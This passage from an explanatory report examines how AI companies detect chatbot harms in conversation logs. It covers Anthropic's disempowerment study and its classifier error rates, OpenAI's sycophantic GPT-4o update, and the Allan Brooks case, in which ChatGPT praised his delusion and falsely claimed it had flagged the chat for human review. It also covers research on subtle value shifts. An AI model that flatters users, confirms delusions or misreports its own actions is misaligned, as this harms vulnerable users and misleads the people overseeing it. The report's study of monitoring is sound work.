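That earlier set consisted of conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Staff are allowed to read these, so the researchers could also compare the classifiers with human judgement, which they couldn't do with the 1.5 million private conversations.

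### What "within one level" allows

One person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with the models'. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Sonnet matched the person's rating slightly more often but made more large errors, so the researchers chose Opus.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts any rating within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would meet that standard except when the human rating was "severe". If the human ratings were spread evenly across the levels, random guessing would meet it 62.5% of the time. Opus did far better than that, with only 13 of its 350 ratings off by two levels or more. But a rating that is off by one level can still label a moderate case as severe, and the published rates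 of severe cases depend on that distinction.

The study's rates imply that about 8,850 in every million conversations have moderate potential for action distortion and 167 have severe potential. If Opus rated 2% of the moderate cases one level too high, it would produce 177 false severe cases, more than the entire severe count.

The test was also small, covering only 50 conversations. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 100, nearly all of the 1,140 could be mistakes. The test can't rule this out, because a classifier that made no such mistake in 50 tries could still misjudge up to about 6% of harmless conversations. And with only one human rater, we don't know how often two people would agree on these levels.

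To test the screening, the researchers ran both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 conversations from the feedback data. Haiku discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for this loss would raise the published rates by roughly a seventh, a small error compared with the others. But the test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal cases that both models would miss. Both are versions of Claude, as is the model they were checking.

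The clusters showed that Opus had misclassified some conversations as authority projection, an error the accuracy test had missed. Opus flagged 539 conversations for moderate or severe authority projection, but in many of them the roles were reversed, with users demanding that Claude call them "Master". Some merely contained lines such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. The researchers learned this without reading the conversations. This is a useful check on a classifier, provided that the model writing the summaries correctly describes the conversations that the rating model misjudged.

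### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The conversations took place on Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
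| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% is a coincidence, because it is the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude seemed to confirm delusions or supply made-up information, whether or not the user was ill.

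The rate varied widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a rate closer to 9.5%. The rate was about 5% both for health and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

In conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude more often endorsed users' existing beliefs than invented new ones. In one severe cluster, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that people were spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most conversations with reality distortion potential escalated as users built on each answer. Conversations of the other two kinds tended to stay at the same level, with users bringing one decision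 after another and Claude supplying verdicts on their partners or complete messages to send. In all three kinds, users usually asked for the responses they received, so a classifier that detected only Claude pressuring reluctant users would miss most of these cases.

Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where the amplifying factors were more severe, which supports using those factors as warning signs. However, some of the correlation is due to overlapping definitions. For example, a user who tells Claude "I trust your judgment more than mine" provides evidence of both value judgement distortion and authority projection. Opus also rated all the scales from the same text, so one misreading could raise several ratings at once.

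A few months later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked more closely at personal advice. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people were asking what to do in their own lives. Claude gave sycophantic answers in 9% of those conversations, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). These rates are much higher than those in the December study, partly because they cover only requests for advice and partly because agreeing too readily is a lower threshold than moderate or severe distortion.

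The follow-up also found a likely cause. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against it, compared with 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic turned these patterns into training scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things had changed between the two models, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training. This is a fairly rare public example of a company measuring a subtle fault in its model's conversations with users and acting on it.

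### When the harm left a trace

Some transcripts contained signs that the potential for harm had become actual harm, which Sharma and colleagues call actualised disempowerment. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. These users credited Claude with revealing something to them that was in fact false, and some reported ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Actualised action distortion appeared in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. Typically, a user had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then returned to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

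The researchers give margins of error of a few thousandths of a percentage point for these figures, but the margins cover only chance variation in which conversations were sampled. Classifier errors could matter much more. The researchers adjusted these two classifiers using just a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many of them in the large dataset they searched for examples. That is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but even one per 10,000 conversations would account for more than half of the action distortion figure.

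Anthropic found no actualised value judgement distortion. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the classifier counted a case only if the user adopted a value from Claude, later regretted it, and blamed Claude, all in the same conversation. The method was therefore less likely to detect a change in values the more complete the change was. For example, if Claude persuaded a user that she owed her family nothing and she sincerely believed it, she would have nothing to regret, so the classifier would not count her. If she changed her mind a year later, she would be unlikely to reopen the old chat to say so.

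The researchers also had no confirmed example to test this classifier on. It flagged some conversations in the feedback data, because the paper reports how users rated them, but nobody has shown that it can reliably detect real cases.

The definitions may also explain the order of the three results. For reality distortion, it was enough for a user to express firm belief in something false that Claude had told them. Action distortion required both an action and regret. Value judgement distortion required regret about a change in one's values, which is a private matter. The rates fall from 0.048% to 0.018% to zero as the required evidence becomes harder for a user to leave in a conversation, so we can't tell from them which harm is most common.

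Privacy rules also limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. They could not see what a user did next unless the user came back to the same chat and mentioned it. The researchers therefore consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, though false alarms could inflate them.

Studying conversations separately also affects the figures for potential. If a user asks Claude about her job, her boyfriend and her diet in one long chat, it may be rated severe for action distortion potential, whereas separate chats on each subject may all be rated mild. The rate of severe action distortion potential, 1 in 6,000 conversations, may be low partly because few people rely on Claude for every part of their lives in a single conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards also work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests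 studying users instead of conversations, which would mean linking a person's chats, including the most private ones.

### Why satisfied users are not a good sign

Sharma and colleagues tested whether users' thumbs-down ratings could warn a company about bad conversations. Of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The same pattern appeared across topics, so it was not simply that people give higher ratings when they talk about their personal lives.

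Users gave well below-average ratings to conversations with signs of actualised value judgement or action distortion. This is partly a result of the method, because the classifiers looked for regret. But users who showed signs of actualised reality distortion still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because someone who believes that Claude has uncovered a plot against them would be grateful.

Ratings therefore reveal harm only after the user has noticed it, and before that they can be misleading. Suppose 5% of rated conversations have worrying potential and 85% of those get a thumbs-up, compared with 79.5% of the rest. If the worrying share doubles to 10%, the overall approval rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points, so managers who watched only that rate would think the product had improved slightly.

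Approval in the feedback data rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, even as disempowerment potential became more common. Better models probably explain much of the rise. But general improvements may also have hidden a small group of users who were coming to harm, and they can easily do so, which is a problem for anyone using the approval score as a warning.

The result does not prove that people prefer to be misled. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. People who discuss their marriage with Claude over a hundred messages probably already liked it, and people who rate conversations at all may be unusual. Whatever the reason for a high rating, an early-warning system can't treat it as evidence that a conversation was safe. The reason matters more for training, because companies use human preferences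 to shape their models. The researchers ran a separate experiment to test whether this rewards disempowering replies.

Asking users again a few weeks later, once they have sent the message or left the job, might work better. Anthropic has proposed follow-up interviews with people who asked Claude for advice. These could reveal regret that users didn't express in the original chat, but would still miss people who never discover that what Claude told them was false.

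## How quickly a change in harm can be noticed

Anthropic's study of disempowerment covered a single week, and OpenAI's October estimates are for a typical week. An early-warning system has to detect changes in such figures early enough for people to act.

Detection lag is the time it takes for five things to happen. The harm first has to leave a sign in the text of conversations. Someone then has to define that sign, and someone has to build a classifier for it and run it on the logs. The count has to change by more than it normally does. Finally, the result has to reach a person who can act on it.

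Suppose a new model starts drawing some users into delusions, and the signs show up in their chats after a week. If staff then need four weeks to agree on a definition, eight to build and test a classifier, and two to collect enough data, the company learns of the problem after 15 weeks. With the definition and classifier ready in advance, the company would learn of it after three. Events at OpenAI in 2025 show how long each part can take in practice.

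### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some of the replies users reported, including one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

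According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

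OpenAI could react within days because the fault was obvious without a classifier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes immediate complaints from the most vocal users, one of whom had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential.

Before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, which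 it later called the wrong decision.

The model did well on the A/B test, but the test was a poor check on this particular fault because it measured users' approval, which the model had been trained partly to win. The update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI admitted in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

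Measuring sycophancy in the same A/B test would have taken very little data. Suppose 10% of the old version's replies were flattering and 15% of the new version's were. With 1,000 replies from each, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. A change in a model's behaviour can appear in a large share of its replies from the first day, whereas signs of psychosis appear in few users and may take weeks to develop. This is a good reason for an early warning system to monitor the model's replies as well as users' messages.

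The rollback also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this included the March version. Its flattery was harder to notice than that of the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

### Three weeks in May

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He told NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that for a couple of years he had asked ChatGPT ordinary questions, such as whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025, after the rollback, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s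 how it happens*, a reprint of the New York Times story that made his case public in August, reports 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. Measuring time spent could therefore have identified him without any software reading his conversations.

Signs also appeared early in the text. Toronto Life reports that 36 messages after Brooks first asked about pi, ChatGPT was comparing him favourably with some of the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy.

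Brooks broke free after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Brooks tried to raise the alarm. ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. They sent mostly generic replies, some with advice about personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. This was a complete failure in the last part of the lag, because OpenAI had a detailed report from the person harmed and it never reached anyone who could act on it.

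In October, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, published an analysis of the transcript, which Brooks had let him read. Adler used classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who had used the company's own tools could have seen the signs. He told Nolan that the signal had been disconnected from the rest of the safety process.

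Adler is right that the transcript contained a strong signal. But his test can't show how well a live alarm would have worked, because that depends on how often ordinary conversations get similar scores. For example, ChatGPT might also agree with nearly everything said by someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Suppose an alarm flags every user for whom more than 85% of replies show unwavering agreement. Suppose also that 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and that the alarm catches 95% of them. If 5% of other users also exceed the limit, only about one in 76 flagged users has signs, and the alarm would be almost useless for finding individuals. If only 0.1% of other users exceed it, about two in five flagged users have signs, and the alarm would be very good for this purpose. Brooks's transcript is equally consistent with either rate among other users.

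The 95% is a guess too. Adler chose a conversation that he already knew had gone badly, and its many messages are still only one case. OpenAI could have filled both gaps much more easily than Adler. It had already run EmoClassifiersV1 on three million conversations without anyone reading them, so it could have run the classifiers on a random sample of users and checked how many scored as high as Brooks.

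### Who noticed first

OpenAI had received warnings before Brooks asked about pi. In March, Altman and other executives got many strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked several colleagues to look into it. In the same month, a mother complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about her son's delusions, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Gizmodo published the text of several complaints, including one from a mother who had been unable to find a contact number for OpenAI.

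Also in March, OpenAI and MIT published their research on emotional use, which found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. As a remedy, the safety researchers wanted to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea made no progress for months.

| Warning in 2025 | Who noticed first | What OpenAI did |
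|---|---|---|
| Strange emails, March | Users | Executives asked staff to look into them |
| Worse outcomes among heavy users, March | Researchers at OpenAI and MIT | Left the idea of break reminders aside for months |
| Flattering update, April | OpenAI's own testers, before launch | Launched it, then withdrew it within days |
| Brooks's delusion, May | Brooks, with help from Gemini | Sent mostly generic replies |
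| A pattern of similar cases, June | Journalists | Released a less validating model in August |
| The number of users affected | OpenAI, some time after the August release | Published estimates on 27 October |

The journalists' row refers to a New York Times article by Hill that Longreads (2025) recommended in mid-June. OpenAI was already working on the problem by then, since its head of safety systems gave an internal talk that month about protecting vulnerable users. The row therefore shows who told the public, but people inside OpenAI may have seen the pattern earlier.

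Only the last row came from aggregate analysis. In the spring, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard had already suggested in a medical journal in August 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, and *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* includes that date in its timeline. OpenAI also had classifiers for related behaviour. Most of the delay seems to have occurred because nobody decided to run such a tool on live traffic and make someone responsible for the result.

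OpenAI also made its main fix before it counted the people affected. In August it released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusions, and its safety team took the sample behind the 0.07% estimate afterward. The company has published no matching figure for the spring, so outsiders can't tell whether the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Monitoring should reveal that kind of change.

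People outside the company must also wait for publication, and that wait may be longer for bad news. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI released its estimates when it announced that its latest model handled these conversations much better.

### When a change stands out from noise

Suppose OpenAI had been counting since March. How soon it could have noticed a rise depends on the size of the rise and the size of the sample. Counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count. To compare a count a from one period with a count b from the next, using samples of equal size, an analyst can calculate

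z = (b − a) ÷ √(a + b)

z is the change in the number of cases divided by the typical size of a change due to chance alone. With a million users in each sample, a prevalence of 0.07% gives 700 cases, and a 10% rise gives 770. The change is 70, and the typical change due to chance is about 38 (the square root of 700 + 770), so z is about 1.8. Chance produces a rise at least that large in about one of every 30 comparisons. With ten million users in each sample, the counts are 7,000 and 7,700 and z is about 5.8, which chance would practically never produce.

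A company that compares counts every week needs a stricter standard than "once in 30". If the alarm level is a z of 1.8, one measure will produce about two false alarms a year, and a set of 25, the number in EmoClassifiersV1, will produce about 47. Staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the level to a z of 3 cuts the total to about two a year, but each sample then needs about 5.5 million users to detect a 10% rise nine times out of ten.

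These figures assume that the company counts real cases without error. The classifier from the October example, with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, would flag 1,629 people in the first million and 1,692 in the second. Most of these flags would be false positives, so a 10% rise in cases would produce a 4% rise in flags, and z would fall from 1.8 to about 1.1. With ten million users, z would be about 3.5.

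Sampling noise need not add much delay for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and large changes are visible even in small samples. If the number of cases doubled, a sample of 100,000 users would give a z-score of 4.8.

Gradual changes are easier to miss. If prevalence rose by 1% a week, it would be up by two-thirds after a year, yet even with ten million users, the z-score for the difference between one week and the next would start at only about 0.6. An alarm that compares each week with the previous one would probably not go off all year. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline from before the rise solves this, as long as what counts as a case doesn't change over the year.

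### When the classifier changes instead

A larger sample does not correct classifier errors, and a change in those errors can look like a large change in users. Suppose there are 700 cases in a million users in both periods, and the classifier catches 630 of them each time. If its specificity slips from 99.9% to 99.8%, false flags double from 999 to 1,999, and the total number of flags rises by 61%, from 1,629 to 2,629.

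An analyst who still assumed the old specificity would correct for false flags and conclude that cases had risen from 700 to about 1,800. The z would be about 15, which is strong statistical evidence for the wrong conclusion, and a bigger sample would make it stronger. A much smaller change in specificity could cause the opposite mistake. If specificity improved by just 0.006 percentage points, the fall in false flags would hide a real 10% rise in cases.

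Such slips can have ordinary causes besides new slang. After the newspaper stories of June 2025, healthy people may have asked ChatGPT whether they had "AI psychosis", and a classifier could mistake some of these questions for symptoms. The company may also upgrade the model behind the classifier, and the new model may apply the same instructions a little differently.

### Fixed classifiers and old conversations

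The last of these causes is the easiest to remove. The company can freeze the classifier by keeping the same question wording and the same model version. It can also keep a fixed set of test conversations, written for the purpose or donated by volunteers, and run the classifier on them every week. If the number of flags changes, the classifier has changed.

Test conversations from March won't contain slang that appears by September, though, so the company also needs new ones. To reliably notice a drop in the classifier's accuracy on harmless conversations from 99.9% to 99.8%, it would have to test about 100,000 new conversations known to be harmless. The classifier would wrongly flag about 200 of them instead of 100. With 10,000 conversations, it would wrongly flag about 20 instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few companies could get people to read 100,000 conversations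 every few months, even if users agreed.

A frozen classifier also goes out of date. When staff write a better one, they can run it on old conversations as well as new ones, so that the same classifier measures the whole period. This only works if the company has kept the old conversations, which conflicts with deleting private data promptly. Anthropic normally keeps Claude conversations for a limited time, so to study a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer.

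The same classifiers scored all of these conversations, which dated from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also became more common in the summer, then declined towards the end of the period. A change of classifier can't explain these trends, though the classifiers may have scored conversations differently because of the writing style of newer models.

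Sharma and colleagues considered several other explanations. Personal subjects became more common, which would raise the overall rate, but rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Signs of vulnerability in users increased substantially. The researchers doubt that people's lives were getting steadily worse, and think it more likely that users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people had started rating conversations.

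They also suggest that better models may have led to fewer complaints about basic failures, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings. Approval rose from 75.7% to 83.7%. If the number of thumbs-up ratings stayed the same, the total number of ratings fell by about 10%. Even if none of the missing complaints had involved disempowerment, a disempowerment rate of 5% would have risen only to about 5.5%. Fewer complaints could therefore explain a small rise but not a large one, unless the people giving thumbs-up ratings had changed too.

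The increase roughly coincides with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping when the models came out, so the researchers don't think the releases can fully explain it. New models may have contributed indirectly, by changing who used Claude and what they used it for, but the study did not establish the cause.

Anthropic published the result in January 2026, about seven months after the sharpest rise. The data ran until November, so the full analysis can't have been finished much earlier, and the company has not said whether anyone saw the rise while it was happening. Noise would not have hidden the rise. The sample averages about 40,000 rated conversations a month. If 5% of them had disempowerment potential, a 10% rise would take the monthly count from 2,000 to 2,200, a z-score of about 3.1. Somebody who ran the classifiers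 every month could have seen a rise of that size during the summer. That would have been enough to start an investigation, even though they would not have known the cause.

### Staged releases

A company can test whether a new model caused a change in harm by releasing it first to a random group of users and running the same classifier on their conversations and everyone else's. News stories, school holidays and new slang affect both groups equally, so they can't explain a difference between the groups.

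ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so releasing a new model to 1% of them would have reached five million people. If 0.07% of users on the old model showed signs of psychosis or mania and the new model raised that rate by 10%, there would be 3,500 cases among five million users of the old model and 3,850 among five million users of the new one. That difference has a z-score of about 4.1, which is large enough to detect the rise before the other 99% of users had the new model.

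The classifier can still mislead if the new model writes differently from the old one, because the classifier's false alarm rate may then change only in the group using the new model. A classifier that reads only the user's messages reduces this risk, though people also adapt their style to the chatbot's. A bigger problem is that harm can take weeks to develop. Brooks's delusion lasted three weeks, so a test that ended after a few days could have missed most of the harm to someone like him. The company could keep a small group on the old model for months after the launch to continue the comparison, but if the new model turns out to be safer, that group will have spent months using the more harmful model.

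A staged release also shows only the difference between two models. If OpenAI had compared its April update with the March version, it would have measured how much more sycophantic the update was. It would have missed the sycophancy that both versions shared, which was still in ChatGPT when Brooks asked about pi.

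## Influence too weak to see in any single conversation

A staged release can show that a new model draws more people into delusions, because a classifier can detect signs of delusions in the transcripts. A chatbot could also affect people in ways that leave no such signs. Suppose Ruth, a tired nurse, asks Claude about family invitations every few weeks. Each time, Claude kindly tells her that it is fine to look after herself, which is reasonable advice. By the end of the year, she has gone to two family dinners instead of five. Claude's advice may have made the difference, or she may have been drifting apart from her family anyway. A year of transcripts wouldn't show which, because they don't record what Ruth would have done without Claude.

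One family's missed dinners are a small matter, but Claude has many users. If it favors the same choices with all of them, it could change what many people do, even if none of its answers is bad.

### Why judging replies one by one fails

A classifier compares each reply with a description of a bad reply. Suppose that, on questions like Ruth's, an old model opens with the case for staying at home in 50% of its replies and a new one does so in 55%. Either order is acceptable, so the classifier flags nothing from either model, and the new model's lean can be seen only across the whole set of replies.

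The same problem affects the best-known estimate of political bias in a chatbot. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of real traffic showed signs of political bias. A model graded each reply for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as its own or covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask slanted political questions. If one reply in 100 touched on politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. The post doesn't give the score at which a reply counts as biased, so the total could be zero even if every political answer leaned slightly.

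Users seem to have a different impression. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Their perception doesn't prove that the slant exists, but both findings could be right, because OpenAI's denominator includes nonpolitical uses such as recipes and spreadsheets.

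Influence can also build up over time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and makes the alternatives harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and note that repeated conversations can also help someone learn or feel less lonely.

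Counting weak signs over a long period is a partial remedy. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built classifiers at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. One such reply may be harmless, so they propose tracking how often the behaviours recur. A classifier that needs little compute picks out likely cases, and a language model checks them. On human-labelled replies, this combination had an average precision of 86% and recall of 76%. In a set of conversations related to delusions, flagged replies clustered within conversations far more than expected by chance.

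That could help identify someone in a spiral like Allan Brooks's. It would not help with Ruth, because each of the eight behaviours is visible in a single reply, and it would make no sense to add "tells a tired person to rest" to the list. Akpinar and colleagues chose to measure the chatbot's behaviour because a company's usage data doesn't show what happens to users afterwards.

### What experiments have found

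Experiments can supply the missing comparison, and they leave little doubt that chatbots can shift people's views without their noticing. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

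*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026) found the same effect in two further experiments with autocomplete suggestions, with 2,582 participants in total. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them afterwards made no difference to how much their views changed.

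Those assistants were biased on purpose. A more realistic test for everyday use is whether a model still influences people when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Most of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had written.

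All three chatbots shifted people's priorities towards personal goals, such as achievement, and away from obligations to others. The shift was small to moderate, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). People's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far they moved. Ruth's imagined year goes in the same direction. But the chatbots' effect had almost disappeared by the next task, and each group had only about 50 people.

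In the larger *DeliberationBench* study, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either policy proposals or travel with one of six ordinary models. People who discussed policy changed their views more than those who discussed travel. About 44% of the policy group said the conversation had changed their views, so people can sometimes notice influence, at least when they have just discussed the subject openly.

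Classifiers for sycophancy may not catch this kind of influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that sycophancy was nearly universal but did not affect whether people changed their minds. Models persuaded best when told to argue for a position they already leaned towards. Looking for emotional pressure might not work well either. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared five models' everyday advice with Reddit replies and found that appeals to negative emotion were more typical of the humans.

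Whether small effects add up depends on how fast they fade, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong et al., 2026) found that changes in moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, but its chatbot was trying to change people's minds, and only 47 participants completed the follow-up. The best estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), which reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. A month after a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

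Suppose an ordinary conversation shifts someone's view by one point on a 100-point scale, 40% of that shift remains after a month, and the person has one such conversation a week. If every conversation has the same effect and the effects fade at a steady rate, the view settles about five points from where it started. If the effect fades within an hour, as it may have in the experiment on values, the view returns to its starting point before the next conversation. Nobody has published a test of which of these happens in ordinary use.

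### Comparing whole sets of answers

A company can find a lean in its model by comparing thousands of replies. In the example about family invitations, 10,000 replies from each model would be plenty to distinguish 50% from 55%, because chance would practically never produce a gap that large.

Anthropic has already made a broad profile of this kind. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement as well as facts. For each one, Claude listed the values that seemed to guide its replies. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, that implies it values personal agency. The researchers found 3,307 values, and "healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice.

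Either answer about the job is fine, but if a new version of Claude gave one of them much more often, it could affect many careers. Comparing profiles could detect that change. With samples this large, a rise in one value from 6.0% to 6.3% of conversations would have a z-score of about 5. Huang and colleagues found noticeable differences between Claude models, though they acknowledge that a single week of data can't show trends.

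Such a difference might also come from the users. If more people asked about relationships in March than in February, Claude would mention healthy boundaries more often without having changed. Putting the same questions to both versions avoids this problem. OpenAI's political test does this with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. In that test, strongly worded liberal questions pulled OpenAI's models further from neutrality than strongly worded conservative ones did, a difference that no single reply could have shown.

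*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how to tell whether a difference between versions of a model is real. The tester first compares two samples of answers from the same version, where any difference is noise. The tester then works out the smallest change the test could reliably detect, so a result of "no change" means that any change is probably smaller than that. With 180 questions on a trait, Kaplan could detect shifts of a few percentage points in two small models. An overall score across several traits would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in a few of them.

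Kaplan trained one of these models on harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before replying, its answers looked normal as long as no more than three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers had clearly shifted. A company that tests only one setting could therefore miss a change that affects users of another.

Tests that ask Claude fixed questions need no user data, so privacy rules restrict only comparisons of real conversations that depend on who is asking. To learn whether Claude encourages women to give up paid work more often than men in similar circumstances, an analyst would need to know users' sex and something about their families. Even then, the result would describe only Claude's advice, since users may have ignored it.

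### Following people over time

Following the same users for months could reveal gradual changes in what they write. For example, people who often ask for personal advice might mention their friends less as the year goes on. To see this, a company has to link each person's conversations and store them, or at least their classifier labels, which creates a history more sensitive than any one chat. Anthropic's disempowerment study did not link conversations, although Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions compound as people act on them and end up in situations that don't reflect their values.

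OpenAI has begun to connect conversations for the narrower purpose of helping ChatGPT recognise requests that look harmless unless read alongside an earlier conversation. It introduced temporary safety notes for this in May 2026. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, the notes improved safe replies by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Across more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes that could carry over into later conversations.

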